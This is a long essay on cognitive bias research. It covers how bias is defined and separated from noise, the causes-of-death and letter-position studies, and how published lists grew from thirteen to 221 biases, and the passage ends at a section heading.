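Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A woman who turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 gives up an average gain of $25 (half of 150 minus half of 100), but she hasn't got any fact wrong. If reality is the standard, she shows no bias unless she misjudges how much the loss would hurt. Gigerenzer and Kelly allow a norm to replace the true value, but calling her biased on that basis requires a reason why she ought to maximise her average winnings. It is also uncertain how common loss aversion is. Gigerenzer cites a 2018 review by Gal and Rucker, who concluded that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains.

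Tversky and Kahneman studied framing effects, in which a change of wording changes people's choices, without needing a true value to compare those choices with. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same options are worded as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, most people prefer the gamble. Kahneman explains that he and Tversky counted such reversals as framing effects only if people agreed, on reflection, that the two problems were effectively identical. The people making the choice therefore set the standard, and the researcher doesn't have to decide how much a loss should matter.

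People tend to judge themselves more favourably than the evidence warrants, which Kelly mentions as an everyday example of bias. Such self-serving judgments are systematic and often false, so most of the definitions in the table cover them. The 1974 usage does not, because it contrasted "cognitive" with "motivational". Many later writers use "cognitive" to mean only that the error is in someone's thinking, whatever its cause. Johnson, for instance, notes that motivated reasoning counts as a bias on Kelly's account because it departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports.

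The 1974 restriction is difficult to apply in practice, because an answer doesn't show the motive behind it. Suppose two flatmates each claim to do 70 percent of the cleaning. Their claims add up to 140 percent, so at least one of them is wrong. Vanity would explain this, but so would availability, since each recalls their own cleaning more easily and was often out when the other cleaned. A researcher could instead ask each flatmate what share of the mess they make. Vanity should then lower both claims, while availability should still raise them.

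Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. In one form it is an error of memory. For example, a man who gave a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning may recall, after the candidate wins, that he said 60 percent. Researchers can easily check his memory against his original estimate. In another form, people who made no forecast say afterwards what they would have predicted, so researchers have to compare their answers with those of people who do not know the outcome. Pohl sorts biases into those of memory, thinking and judgment, but according to Dimara and colleagues he admits that the groups overlap, because a faulty memory can cause a faulty judgment. A definition based only on results can include hindsight bias without specifying which of these causes it.

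A biased method can also give the right answer by luck. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes a hypothetical survey of a single city that, unknown to the pollster, is perfectly representative of the United States. The survey gives an accurate result despite its biased sampling. If a bias is a pattern in results, this one success does not disprove the bias, because the same method would produce errors in other cities. A method that gave the right answer everywhere would not be biased by that definition, however unusual it was.

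Whether a belief counts as biased also depends on the standard used to judge it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly discusses someone who believes, without any evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous. He calls this person biased even though he stipulates that the belief is true. A psychologist would find an error by comparing the belief with the person's evidence, but not by comparing it with the facts.

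### Fallacies, prejudice and statistical bias

A logical fallacy is a fault in an argument. "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained" is a fallacy because somebody may have washed the street, and it would be one even if only one person ever said it. A cognitive bias is a tendency across many judgments, and it may not involve an argument. The walker in the haze, for example, just sees the hill as far away. The two overlap when many people make the same faulty inference. The names are confusing because some biases are called fallacies, such as the gambler's fallacy in the 1974 article.

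Prejudice is an attitude towards a group of people, and the usual objection to it is moral. Johnson describes an admissions evaluator who believes in equality, yet finds an applicant called Mary unsuitable for a mathematics programme for reasons the evaluator never spells out. If the evaluator regularly underrates women with good grades, the prejudice has produced a cognitive bias. But either can exist without the other. An employer who knows that a woman is the best candidate and still rejects her hasn't misjudged her ability, and people who ignore sample size needn't be prejudiced against anyone.

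Statistical bias is the closest relative. Statisticians call a method of estimation biased if its average result, over many samples, differs from the true value:

bias = average estimate − true value

The textbook example is the variance, a measure of how spread out a set of values is. Someone who takes n observations, adds up their squared distances from the sample average and divides by n will get, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With five observations, the average result is 20 percent too low, although the arithmetic is correct and nobody has used a heuristic. Gigerenzer's definition applies the same formula to a person instead of a method, and also allows a norm in place of the true value. Statisticians don't always regard bias as a fault, and sometimes accept a little of it to reduce noise.

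### The comparison with visual illusions

Tversky and Kahneman introduced biases with an example from eyesight, and many later writers have called them cognitive illusions. Like visual illusions, biases are systematic, affect most people, and give researchers clues about how the mind works. The comparison also suggests that knowing about an error doesn't make it go away. Kahneman mentions the Ames room, which is distorted but looks rectangular to almost everyone, even people who know its true shape. He argues that intuitive judgments resemble perception in this respect because they too come to mind quickly and without effort.

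Gigerenzer thinks this comparison misleads people about both vision and judgment. The eye receives a flat image that is compatible with infinitely many arrangements of solid objects, and the brain has to infer which one is there. An illusion is a by-product of that intelligent inference. His example is a drawing of two tables by the psychologist Roger Shepard. The tabletops have the same shape on the page but look quite different, because the viewer sees them as solid tables receding into the distance. Behavioural economists have used the drawing to show that human judgment is predictably biased. Shepard himself thought it nearly impossible to fool someone who could move around freely and look at a well-lit scene with both eyes.

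This is a good argument against treating illusions as signs of stupidity, though Tversky and Kahneman had said something similar when they wrote that judging distance by clarity "has some validity". But the argument doesn't show that heuristics for judging probability work nearly as well as eyesight, which would take evidence about everyday judgments.

Gigerenzer also denies that people are stuck with their biases, and he cites experiments to support this. Suppose that 10 percent of people have a disease, that a test detects 90 percent of cases, and that it wrongly gives a positive result to 10 percent of healthy people. Most people can't work out the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The problem is much easier with whole numbers. Of 100 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do 9 of the 90 who are healthy, so the chance is 9 in 18, or one half. Gigerenzer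 calls these counts natural frequencies. In one study, 21 percent of 160 gynaecologists solved a similar problem about breast cancer screening, and 87 percent did so after learning to translate it into natural frequencies. A two-hour course raised college students' correct answers from 10 percent to 90 percent, and their scores were the same three months later.

These large effects are a serious problem for anyone who makes persistence part of the definition. But they fit the comparison with illusions better than Gigerenzer allows. Measuring Shepard's two table tops with a ruler shows that they are the same shape, but they still look different. Similarly, the students may have learned a method for reaching the right answer while their first impression of the original problem stayed the same. Kahneman distinguishes involuntary impressions from the judgments people then make, and the training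 studies measured judgments.

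## What it means for an error to be systematic and predictable

Definitions of bias agree that the error has to be systematic, but Tversky and Kahneman never defined that word. In 1974, they came closest in the summary of their article, where they wrote that heuristics lead to "systematic and predictable errors". The phrase could mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

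At its weakest, calling errors systematic means that they don't average out to zero. Statisticians call this bias, and we can infer little about individuals from it. If nine out of ten people guess a length correctly and the other guesses 100 metres too high, the group's average error is 10 metres.

A stronger claim is that the same error recurs. Most people make it, and so do other people at other times or in other places.

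The strongest claim is that anyone who knows the heuristic can predict which way people will go wrong on a problem nobody has tried yet. Tversky and Kahneman said something like this about anchoring. They reasoned that because people start from the chance of a single step or part, they should overestimate the chance that a whole plan will succeed and underestimate the chance that a complex machine will fail. But they wrote only that the direction of the error can "sometimes" be inferred from the structure of the problem.

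### Separating bias from noise

Statisticians often score a set of estimates by squaring each error and taking the average. This mean squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each person's error is the group's average error (the bias) plus that person's distance from the average. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the distance squared, and twice the product of the bias and the distance. The product term averages to zero across the group because the distances above and below the average cancel out. The average squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the variance, which measures the noise.

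Suppose that two groups of five people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate.

| | Guesses (kg) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 104, 108, 110, 112, 116 | 10 | 16 | 100 + 16 = 116 |
| Group B | 87, 89, 100, 111, 113 | 0 | 116 | 0 + 116 = 116 |

The two groups are equally inaccurate, but the average guess is exactly right in Group B and 10 kilograms too high in Group A. A researcher who reports only the size of people's errors, not their direction, can't tell which kind of group they belong to.

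In real data the average error is never exactly zero, so the researcher also has to ask whether chance could have produced it. Individual errors in Group B are typically about 11 kilograms. By chance alone, the average error of five such guesses would typically be about 5 kilograms away from zero (11 divided by the square root of 5), so an average error of that size would be poor evidence of bias. With 500 guesses, it would typically be only half a kilogram away.

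### Causes of death

A well-known finding about public misjudgment shows how hard it can be to tell bias from noise. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked volunteers at the University of Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. To give a sense of scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. After they dropped a few people with extreme answers, 39 remained in the first group and 31 in the second. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

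| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, motor accident group | Average estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The estimates generally rose with the true numbers, but not nearly fast enough. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the primary bias: people overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. In the motor accident group, the changeover came at about 800 deaths a year. (That group also gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because it had started from a larger number.)

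In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) asked 45 people in Germany to estimate deaths from the same causes and found the same pattern when they looked at the estimates for each true number. When they instead looked at the true number for each estimate, people seemed to underestimate the rare causes and overestimate the common ones. For estimates between 10 and 100 deaths, Gigerenzer reads true numbers of roughly 50 to 500 off their curve.

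The explanation is regression toward the mean, which the flight instructors in the 1974 article had overlooked. Suppose that a middling cause kills 1,000 people, that the estimates are as spread out as the true numbers, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. Measure distance from the middle in steps, each of which multiplies or divides by ten. Then the best prediction of either quantity from the other lies only 0.8 times as far from the middle:

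- A cause that kills 10 people is two steps below the middle. The average estimate for such causes is 1.6 steps below, or about 25, so people seem to overestimate it.
- An estimate of 10 is also two steps below the middle. The causes that attract such estimates are on average 1.6 steps below, and kill about 25, so people seem to underestimate them.

The same thing happens in reverse at the top of the scale, where 100,000 becomes about 40,000 whichever way the prediction goes.

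Gigerenzer goes too far in concluding that neither bias exists and that both curves result from unsystematic noise. Suppose that each person's guess, measured in steps, were the true number plus a random error that averaged zero. The average guess for botulism would then be about right, however much people disagreed, and the usual plot would show no primary bias. The guesses would also be more spread out than the true numbers, because noise adds spread. My example produced flattening because it assumed equal spreads, which requires something to pull the estimates towards the middle. Gigerenzer himself defines a bias as a gap between the average judgment and the true value, and the Oregon data contain such a gap. Even after averaging over 39 people, the estimate for botulism is 379 deaths instead of 2.

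The reversal undermines the claim that vivid memories cause the primary bias by distorting people's judgments. Many processes would flatten the curve, so a flattened curve is no evidence for that one. Hertwig and colleagues are more careful than Gigerenzer here, saying that noise accounts for a substantial part of the error but not all of it. They suggest that people may avoid very large numbers or may be making a sensible allowance for poor information.

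The formula shows why that allowance, known as shrinkage, improves accuracy. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 around a known average, and memory adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Someone who reports each remembered value unchanged has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.25. Someone who moves every remembered value a fifth of the way towards the average introduces a bias, which adds 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 to the error, but reduces the contribution from noise to 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The adjustment makes this person overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but it also makes their reports more accurate on average.

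#### Errors that recur in one place

Lichtenstein and colleagues also found errors that the flattened curve could not explain. Diabetes killed twice as many Americans as homicide, but both groups put homicide well ahead. The researchers measured how far each group's estimate for each cause of death lay above or below that group's curve, and called these differences the secondary bias. The two groups' secondary biases correlated at 0.91. Independent random errors would not correlate this strongly, so the two groups must have shared some of their misjudgments.

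Warnings did not help. In one follow-up, 29 students read an explanation of how publicity and memorable deaths distort judgment, then tried to improve on earlier people's wrong answers. On average, 53.8 percent of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4 percent for 27 students who read no explanation.

Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the most overestimated causes of death were sensational, like tornadoes and homicide, while the most underestimated were what they called quiet killers, such as diabetes and stroke. They suspected that news coverage was the reason. The local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Many later writers treated it as established that media coverage makes people overestimate dramatic dangers.

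Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this with the Oregon data and two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and compared each cause's rank in people's estimates with its true rank. He reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor for people overestimating dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones was 8.2 in Oregon, but 0.22 in each of the other two datasets. For all three combined it was 0.14, so the data were about seven times more probable if there was no such effect. The media exaggerated dramatic causes in all three countries.

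Comparing ranks can miss smaller distortions, as Pachur acknowledges, and he did not test whether the Germans and Swiss had other misjudgments in common. But his results show how much the recurrence of an error depends on who is studied. Two groups from one campus misjudged almost exactly the same causes, yet the best-known description of their errors did not fit the Germans or the Swiss.

### Biases that come from noise

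Random mistakes alone can produce a bias if the answers have a minimum and a maximum, as probabilities do. Martin Hilbert argued in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (2012) that noise in memory could account for at least eight known biases, including conservatism, the tendency to revise odds too little. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts developed a simple model in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014). In it, people estimate a probability by counting the cases they remember, as probability theory recommends, but they occasionally misread a case.

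Imagine someone who remembers 100 days, of which 10 were rainy, and who has a 10 percent chance of misreading each one. On average this person misses 1 of the 10 rainy days and mistakes 9 of the 90 dry days for rainy ones. The count comes to 9 + 9 = 18, so the estimate is 18 percent instead of 10. If 90 of the days had been rainy, the count would be 81 + 1 = 82. In general, if d is the chance of misreading a case:

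average estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

When d is 0.1, an estimate of 50 percent stays the same and every other estimate moves towards 50. Rainy and dry days are equally likely to be misread, so the estimate of rain is too high only because there were more dry days to misread. The average error is still not zero, it recurs in everyone with this kind of memory, and the formula predicts its direction, even though no heuristic like representativeness is involved.

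The model also predicts which judgments should be free of bias. Suppose 30 of the 100 days were rainy, 40 were windy, 20 were both and 50 were at least one of the two. By the laws of probability, the first two numbers must add up to the same total as the last two, and here both totals are 70. The formula turns the four numbers into 34, 42, 26 and 50. The first three are now wrong, but the totals still match, at 76, because the errors add 6 to each. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's answers came very close to balancing in this way. If people ignored the laws of probability, there would be no obvious reason for their answers to balance.

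In other combinations, the d terms should not cancel. If someone divides the possible weather into three types and judges the probability of each separately, each judgment includes its own d, so the total is (1 − 2d) + 3d, or 110 percent when d is 0.1. People's probabilities for the parts of something do often add up to more than their probability for the whole.

The conjunction rule is a harder test. In well-known problems where people judge one event and a combination that includes it, about 80 to 90 percent rate the combination as more probable, according to *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998). In the simple model, the average estimate for the combination can never be higher than the average for the single event, so random variation should reverse the order no more than about half the time. Costello and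 Watts therefore assumed that people misread combinations more often. For example, if an event has a probability of 5 percent and a combination has a probability of 4 percent, and people misread them 10 and 15 percent of the time, the average estimates are 14 and about 18 percent. The assumption is reasonable, since a combination gives people more to get wrong, but the model would not fit these results without it.

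Later work has also questioned whether noise is the cause. In *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that people read their memories correctly but move their estimates towards the middle because they know their sample is small. For example, someone might recall 8 days, then add one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day before working out the proportion. The average estimate is then 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1, exactly what the noise model gives when d is 0.1. The two models make the same average predictions for single events and for combinations, but differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is windy. In two experiments on conditional probabilities, Zhu and colleagues found that their model predicted the average answers better. If they are right, the pattern comes from a sensible correction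 for a small sample rather than from misreading memories.

Overconfidence raises similar problems. In a typical study, people answer general knowledge questions and say how sure they are. When they say 100 percent, they might be right 90 percent of the time. But Gigerenzer points out that when researchers start from the questions everyone answered correctly, average confidence may be only about 90 percent, which looks like underconfidence. He cites several reanalyses in which regression toward the mean accounted for most or all of the apparent overconfidence. Regression doesn't explain why people's average confidence is sometimes higher than their overall percentage of correct answers, because that is a difference between two averages. He attributes this gap to the choice of questions. For example, most people wrongly think Rome is further south than New York, because Rome is warmer. Temperature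 is usually a good guide to latitude, so a quiz full of such exceptions makes people look more overconfident than they would on a random set of cities. An analysis of 130 studies found almost no overconfidence of this kind when the questions were representative.

### The letter study and its retest

The experiment on the position of letters is weaker evidence of a successful forecast than it first appears. People overestimated how often the letters came first in a word, as they should if they judge by ease of recall, but Tversky and Kahneman did not measure ease of recall in this study. All five of their letters were also exceptions, like Rome and New York, because they came from the minority of consonants that are more common in third position.

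Sedlmeier and colleagues repeated the study in German with a wider range of letters, including vowels. They asked about first and second position, partly because German has no one-letter words to complicate the count. To measure availability, they gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a particular letter in first or second position, and they timed another 20 students as they came up with a single word. On both measures, no letter was easier to produce words for in second position than in first, so if people judge by availability, they should lean towards first position for every letter.

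The rival hypothesis was that people have a fairly good sense of the real frequencies but give answers that are too close to 50 percent. From an older study of letter frequencies, the researchers expected answers to lose about 70 percent of their distance from the middle:

estimate = actual percentage − 0.7 × (actual percentage − 50)

The letter R is a good test case because the two hypotheses predict different estimates. In German, of the R's that appear as the first or second letter of a word, about 20 percent are the first letter. The rival hypothesis predicts that people will estimate about 41 percent, while availability, measured by the number of words people produced, predicts about 60 percent.

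Three studies, with 114, 390 and 77 students, supported the rival explanation. In the largest, each student judged a single letter. For the four consonants that are more common in second position (C, R, N and L), the students' estimates for first position were all below 50 percent, so they correctly judged these letters more common in second position. Across all the letters, the estimates fitted the pattern predicted from real frequencies (an effect size of 0.65, on the scale of a correlation) better than the patterns predicted from two measures of availability (0.35 and 0.45). In the last study, the students spent 90 seconds per task writing down words before they judged any letters, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates shifted slightly towards first position, but the ranking of the letters stayed the same.

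The average error can point either way depending on which letters the experimenter picks, even if people judge all of them the same way. If the researchers had tested only C, R, N and L, they would have reported that people overestimate how often letters come first in a word. But people underestimated this for the consonants that are more common in first position.

This isn't a perfect replication, because the language and the letter position were both different. Sedlmeier and colleagues found only one earlier attempt to repeat the English study with more letters, by Peter White. His subjects were right about all five consonants that are more common in first position and three of the five that are more common in third (N, R and V), but wrong about K and L. Some other measure of availability might also have done better, but the two obvious ones failed. First letters were easier to search by,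 as Tversky and Kahneman had assumed, but people's judgments did not follow from that.

### Are the heuristics too vague to predict anything?

Gigerenzer made a broader version of this complaint in 1996, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. He argued that representativeness, availability and anchoring were labels a researcher could attach to almost any result after seeing it. He repeated the criticism in 2018, calling them "common-sense labels" without formal models.

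One of his examples is that psychologists use representativeness to explain two opposite beliefs about chance. Gamblers who have seen a run of red expect black, while basketball fans who have seen a run of successful shots expect another. If the same heuristic can explain both, it seems to forbid nothing. (Whether basketball players really do have streaks is a separate question.)

A more precise theory can explain both beliefs by one mistake. Gigerenzer mentions the economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, who concluded in 2010 that people expect coin flips to switch between heads and tails 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Someone who believes this and is certain that a roulette wheel is fair will bet on a switch after a run of red. The same person may watch a basketball player without being sure whether the results are random. The person thinks the probability of three repeats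 in a row by chance is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, but for a fifty-fifty process it is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. After the first hit, three more in a row therefore seem about half as likely to happen by chance as they are, and the person credits the player with a hot hand.

So the two beliefs are compatible, but the word "representativeness" does not explain why, because on its own the heuristic fits either one. To predict which belief will appear, a researcher needs a numerical estimate of how often people expect a random sequence to switch, and needs to know whether they think the sequence they are watching is random.

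Gigerenzer's other example concerns base rates. Representativeness explains why people neglect them. But if people give base rates too much weight and revise their odds too little when evidence arrives (conservatism), a researcher can say that they anchored on the base rate and adjusted insufficiently. The 1974 article describes both base-rate neglect, in the study of engineers and lawyers, and conservatism, in the urn problem.

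Neglect of sample size can explain part of this conflict. Someone who judges the urn only by the proportion of red balls will give the same odds after drawing 4 red and 1 white as after drawing 8 red and 2 white. The correct odds are 8 to 1 for the first sample and 64 to 1 for the second. If the person says 20 to 1 both times, that is too high for the first sample and too low for the second. This can't explain all of the conflict, because the odds people gave in such experiments were usually too low even for small samples. But it shows that overreaction and underreaction aren't always evidence of two different heuristics.

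Gigerenzer's 1996 article was a reply to *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, in which Kahneman and Tversky had answered his earlier criticisms that same year. They argued that a heuristic doesn't need a formal definition in advance if researchers can measure it. They had done this in the Tom W. study, where they compared one group's ratings of similarity with another group's judgments of probability.

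This is a good defence of representativeness, at least in problems like that one. The similarity ratings come from people who have not been asked about probability, so they could have failed to predict the probability judgments. It is a weaker defence of how psychologists have used availability. Hertwig and colleagues point out that neither Lichtenstein's team nor later researchers had tested specific predictions from the heuristic in the causes-of-death study, and that they had usually invoked it after the fact. The argument also gives no way to tell which heuristic people will use on a new problem, and measuring resemblance won't predict their answers if they anchor on a number instead.

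Hertwig and colleagues tested availability this way, and it performed better than in the letter study. They asked separate groups how many cases of each disease or cause of death they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances, then used these counts to predict which of two dangers other people would judge more common. The counts also contradicted the original explanation's assumption that the number of cases people recall has little to do with the true number. For the original list of causes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.77. Recall was mostly a good guide to the true numbers, which left open whether it could also predict people's mistakes.

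Most people chose the wrong danger in 199 of the 736 pairs. The recall counts predicted that a majority would be wrong in 236 pairs, including 162 of those 199. These predictions were therefore right 69 percent of the time, although a majority was wrong in only 27 percent of all pairs. A rival model, in which people know the true frequencies but pull them towards the average, could not predict any of these errors, because it never ranks the rarer danger first. Over all the pairs, though, the two models fitted people's choices about equally well.

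## How the list grew from thirteen to more than two hundred

Tversky and Kahneman listed an error in their 1974 article only if they could trace it to one of their three heuristics, which kept the list to thirteen. Later compilers had other purposes. William Remus and Jeffrey Kottemann (1986) and David Arnott (2006) wrote for designers of decision-support software. The psychologist Jonathan Baron was writing a textbook, *Thinking and Deciding*. Buster Benson, who worked in the technology industry, wanted a list he could remember. Dimara and colleagues hoped to help chart designers, and Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, looked for biases that might mislead fact-checkers.

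| Year | List | Biases | What got an entry in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Tversky and Kahneman | 13 | One of three heuristics could explain it |
| 1986 | Remus and Kottemann | about 20 | It seemed relevant to decision-support software |
| 2000 | Baron | 53 | It broke a norm such as Bayes' rule |
| 2006 | Arnott | 37 | It seemed relevant to decision-support software |
| 2016 | Wikipedia, as Benson copied it | 175 | Volunteer editors had added it and nobody had removed it |
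| 2017 | Wikipedia, on 20 November | 176 | The same |
| 2018 | Dimara and colleagues | 154 | It was on Wikipedia and had a study behind it, with three additions |
| 2024 | Soprano and colleagues | 221 | It was on at least one of four existing lists |

The numbers don't rise steadily. Arnott's list was shorter than the one in the 2000 edition of Baron's book, and most lists that researchers drew up themselves had between 10 and 40 entries. Dimara and colleagues, whose review supplies the figures for 1986, 2000 and 2006, suggest two reasons. Researchers mostly listed the biases studied in their own field, so a social psychologist would include favouritism towards one's own group, but a marketing researcher might not. And researchers who wanted to explain biases with a theory needed only enough examples to illustrate it.

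The early compilers also sorted their entries partly by supposed cause. Baron classified each bias by the norm it violated and by its likely explanation. Remus and Kottemann first separated biases that arise from how data are presented from those that arise from how people process data, then subdivided both groups by cause. Arnott linked his categories to parts of a computer system, such as data acquisition and output. Dimara and colleagues thought there was little evidence for these links to complex data work, because experimenters had mostly demonstrated the biases with short written puzzles.

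### Wikipedia's list and the codex

The big increase came from Wikipedia, where anybody can add an entry. *A Visual Study Guide to Cognitive Biases*, a set of illustrated study cards by Fernandez, preserves an early version of Wikipedia's list. He took the text from Wikipedia and credited much of it to one editor, Martin Poulter. The cards cover 104 biases: 19 social, 8 memory, 42 decision-making, and 35 of probability and belief. Fernandez warned that some of the entries might be wrong and that his totals were "not an academic fact".

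He was right to be careful, because egocentric bias, self-serving bias, hindsight bias and outcome bias each appear in two of his categories, which leaves at most 100 different names. Base-rate neglect also has two cards, with different titles. At least five cards linked to Wikipedia articles that nobody had written yet. Two of these biases, authority bias and consistency bias, are now on the list of 221. The other three, notational bias, capability bias and the "last illusion" (the belief that somebody must know what is going on), are no longer on it.

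By September 2016 the Wikipedia list had 175 entries. Benson had used it for years and found it "a bit of a tangled mess", according to the account quoted in Skeptical Science's *Cognitive Bias*. During a four-week paternity leave he copied all 175 into a spreadsheet and removed the duplicates. He combined similar entries, such as the bizarreness effect and the humour effect (people remember odd things and funny things better), and opposite entries, such as optimism bias and pessimism bias. That left about 20 mental strategies. He then grouped these by the problem he thought they solved: too much information, too little meaning, the need to act fast, and deciding what to remember.

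The designer John Manoogian III turned Benson's scheme into a circular poster, the Cognitive Bias Codex, which became popular on social media. The data file behind it, jm3's *Cognitive Bias Codex*, restores all the individual names under Benson's headings, with the label "180+". Benson's reduction to about 20 got much less attention than the larger number. The wiki *Timeline of cognitive biases* reports "approximately 188 recognized cognitive biases" as of 2020, although no organisation officially recognises biases. *Cognitive Biases*, a later version of Benson's page, puts the number of biases at "200+" and cuts the four problems to three.

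Benson's groups are easy to remember, but they depend on his assumption that every bias exists for a reason, mainly to save the brain time or energy. He didn't test this assumption, and sorting biases by their supposed purpose isn't evidence that each one has a purpose.

### The audit by Dimara and colleagues

Dimara and colleagues started from Wikipedia too, because its list of 176 entries was by far the longest they could find. Researchers had not curated that list, so the team looked for one paper per entry that reported an experiment on the bias.

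They first checked the citations in visualisation papers that mentioned the bias. If that failed, they went through the references on Wikipedia. If that also failed, they searched Google Scholar for the name of the bias and the word "experiment", and went through the first page of results, starting with the most cited. If they still had nothing, they tried again with a synonym. A paper had to be peer-reviewed and either report a study that tested for the bias in human subjects or describe someone else's in detail.

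They began with 176 entries and report that 13 were duplicates and 21 had no source. Removing both groups would leave 142, but they say that 151 remained. The figures would fit if nine of the duplicates also had no source, though they don't mention any overlap. The final total is clearer. They added three entries from the research literature to the 151, and the totals for their seven categories add up to 154.

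All three additions concern choices. In the ballot names bias, a candidate's position on the ballot paper affects how many votes they get. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes. In the phantom effect, an unavailable option changes what people choose.

So about one Wikipedia entry in eight had no suitable study to support it. The test was easy to pass. An entry needed only one paper, which could be a small study that nobody had repeated, and Dimara and colleagues did not examine the design of the experiment, the statistics or the size of the effect.

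They were also lenient about duplicates, treating two entries as the same if both led to the same Wikipedia article or the same study. They kept similar biases as separate entries when both the names and the papers differed. So 154 is closer to a count of names that have their own paper than to an estimate of how many distinct errors people make.

#### Sorting by task

To sort the biases by task, Dimara and colleagues went back to each paper and noted what the participants had been doing when the bias appeared. One of them labelled the tasks and two others revised the labels. They then grouped the labels.

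| Task | Biases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 39 | Google effect: forgetting things that are easy to look up |
| Estimation | 33 | Planning fallacy: expecting to finish a task sooner than one does |
| Decision | 33 | Status quo bias: avoiding a choice that requires a change |
| Opinion reporting | 21 | Third-person effect: thinking that propaganda sways other people more than oneself |
| Causal attribution | 12 | Actor-observer bias: blaming circumstances for one's own failures and character for other people's |
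| Hypothesis assessment | 11 | Illusory truth effect: believing a statement after hearing it repeatedly |
| Other | 5 | Ostrich effect: investors checking their portfolios less often when the news is bad |

They also sorted the biases into five "flavours", according to whether the error seemed to involve an association, a comparison with a baseline, reluctance to change, a desired or expected outcome, or a self-centred point of view. They described these groupings as intuitive and less rigorous than the grouping by task.

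The scheme is practical because a designer who knows that users will have to estimate something can look up the 33 estimation biases without first deciding whether availability or noise causes them. Its weakness is that it assigns each bias to only one task, based on one paper. Hindsight bias, for instance, is listed under recall, although only one form of it is an error of memory.

Research had also moved beyond estimation, the subject of almost all of the 1974 article. Estimation accounts for only about a fifth of the 154 biases in the scheme. Recall, opinion reporting and causal attribution together account for 72, or nearly half.

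Wikipedia's editors have since rearranged their list by these tasks and flavours. They have also added the compromise effect and the phantom effect, citing Dimara and colleagues, who had included both because Wikipedia lacked them. Each list now draws on the other, so a bias's appearance on both is not independent evidence that it exists.

### How four lists became 221 biases

Soprano and colleagues combined four lists. Wikipedia's had grown to 227 entries by then. Dimara and colleagues' list had 154, a web page called *Cognitive Biases* by The Decision Lab, an applied research firm, had 103, and Martin Hilbert's paper on noise in memory had nine. After removing duplicates from these 493 entries and clarifying ambiguous names, Soprano and colleagues had 221.

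That is fewer than Wikipedia had by itself, so they must have dropped or merged at least six of Wikipedia's entries. The other three lists can't have added much, which isn't surprising, because nearly all of the 154 had come from Wikipedia. The merger was also incomplete, since none of the three biases that Dimara and colleagues had added appears by name among the 221.

Soprano and colleagues wanted as many biases as possible, so they listed two biases separately even when the difference between them was subtle. They used PRISMA, a set of rules for reporting systematic reviews, including how researchers searched and what they excluded. But they searched for biases instead of studies, and left out the steps in which reviewers calculate effect sizes and assess how trustworthy each study is. Using PRISMA makes their search easier to follow, but it doesn't mean they checked whether the 221 effects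 are real.

#### Choosing 39 for fact-checkers

The researchers then asked which of the 221 might affect fact-checking. A bias qualified if it was clearly defined and described in peer-reviewed literature, and if they could imagine a situation in which it would affect a fact-checker. Two researchers went through the whole list separately, wrote down their reasons and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They included even biases that seemed fairly unlikely to occur, and ended up with 39.

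Some of the situations are plausible, such as a fact-checker who sees a computer's verdict first and trusts it over their own correct judgment, which is automation bias. Soprano and colleagues found literature to support 23 of the 39 situations they had imagined, but none for the other 16, and they ran no experiments of their own. They acknowledge that their selection was partly subjective and that other researchers might have chosen differently.

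The reference cited for an entry doesn't always support it. The backfire effect, for example, is the tendency to believe something more strongly after seeing evidence against it. Soprano and colleagues say it could in principle always occur in fact-checking, and they cite a 2019 article by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter for the effect. But Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues and found none that produced it.

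Finally, Soprano and colleagues sorted the 39 biases by the task-based scheme. Dimara and colleagues had already classified 35 of them, and the two classifications agreed on all 35. Soprano and colleagues used their own judgment to place the other four: consistency bias, courtesy bias, proportionality bias and salience bias.

### Duplicates and doubtful entries

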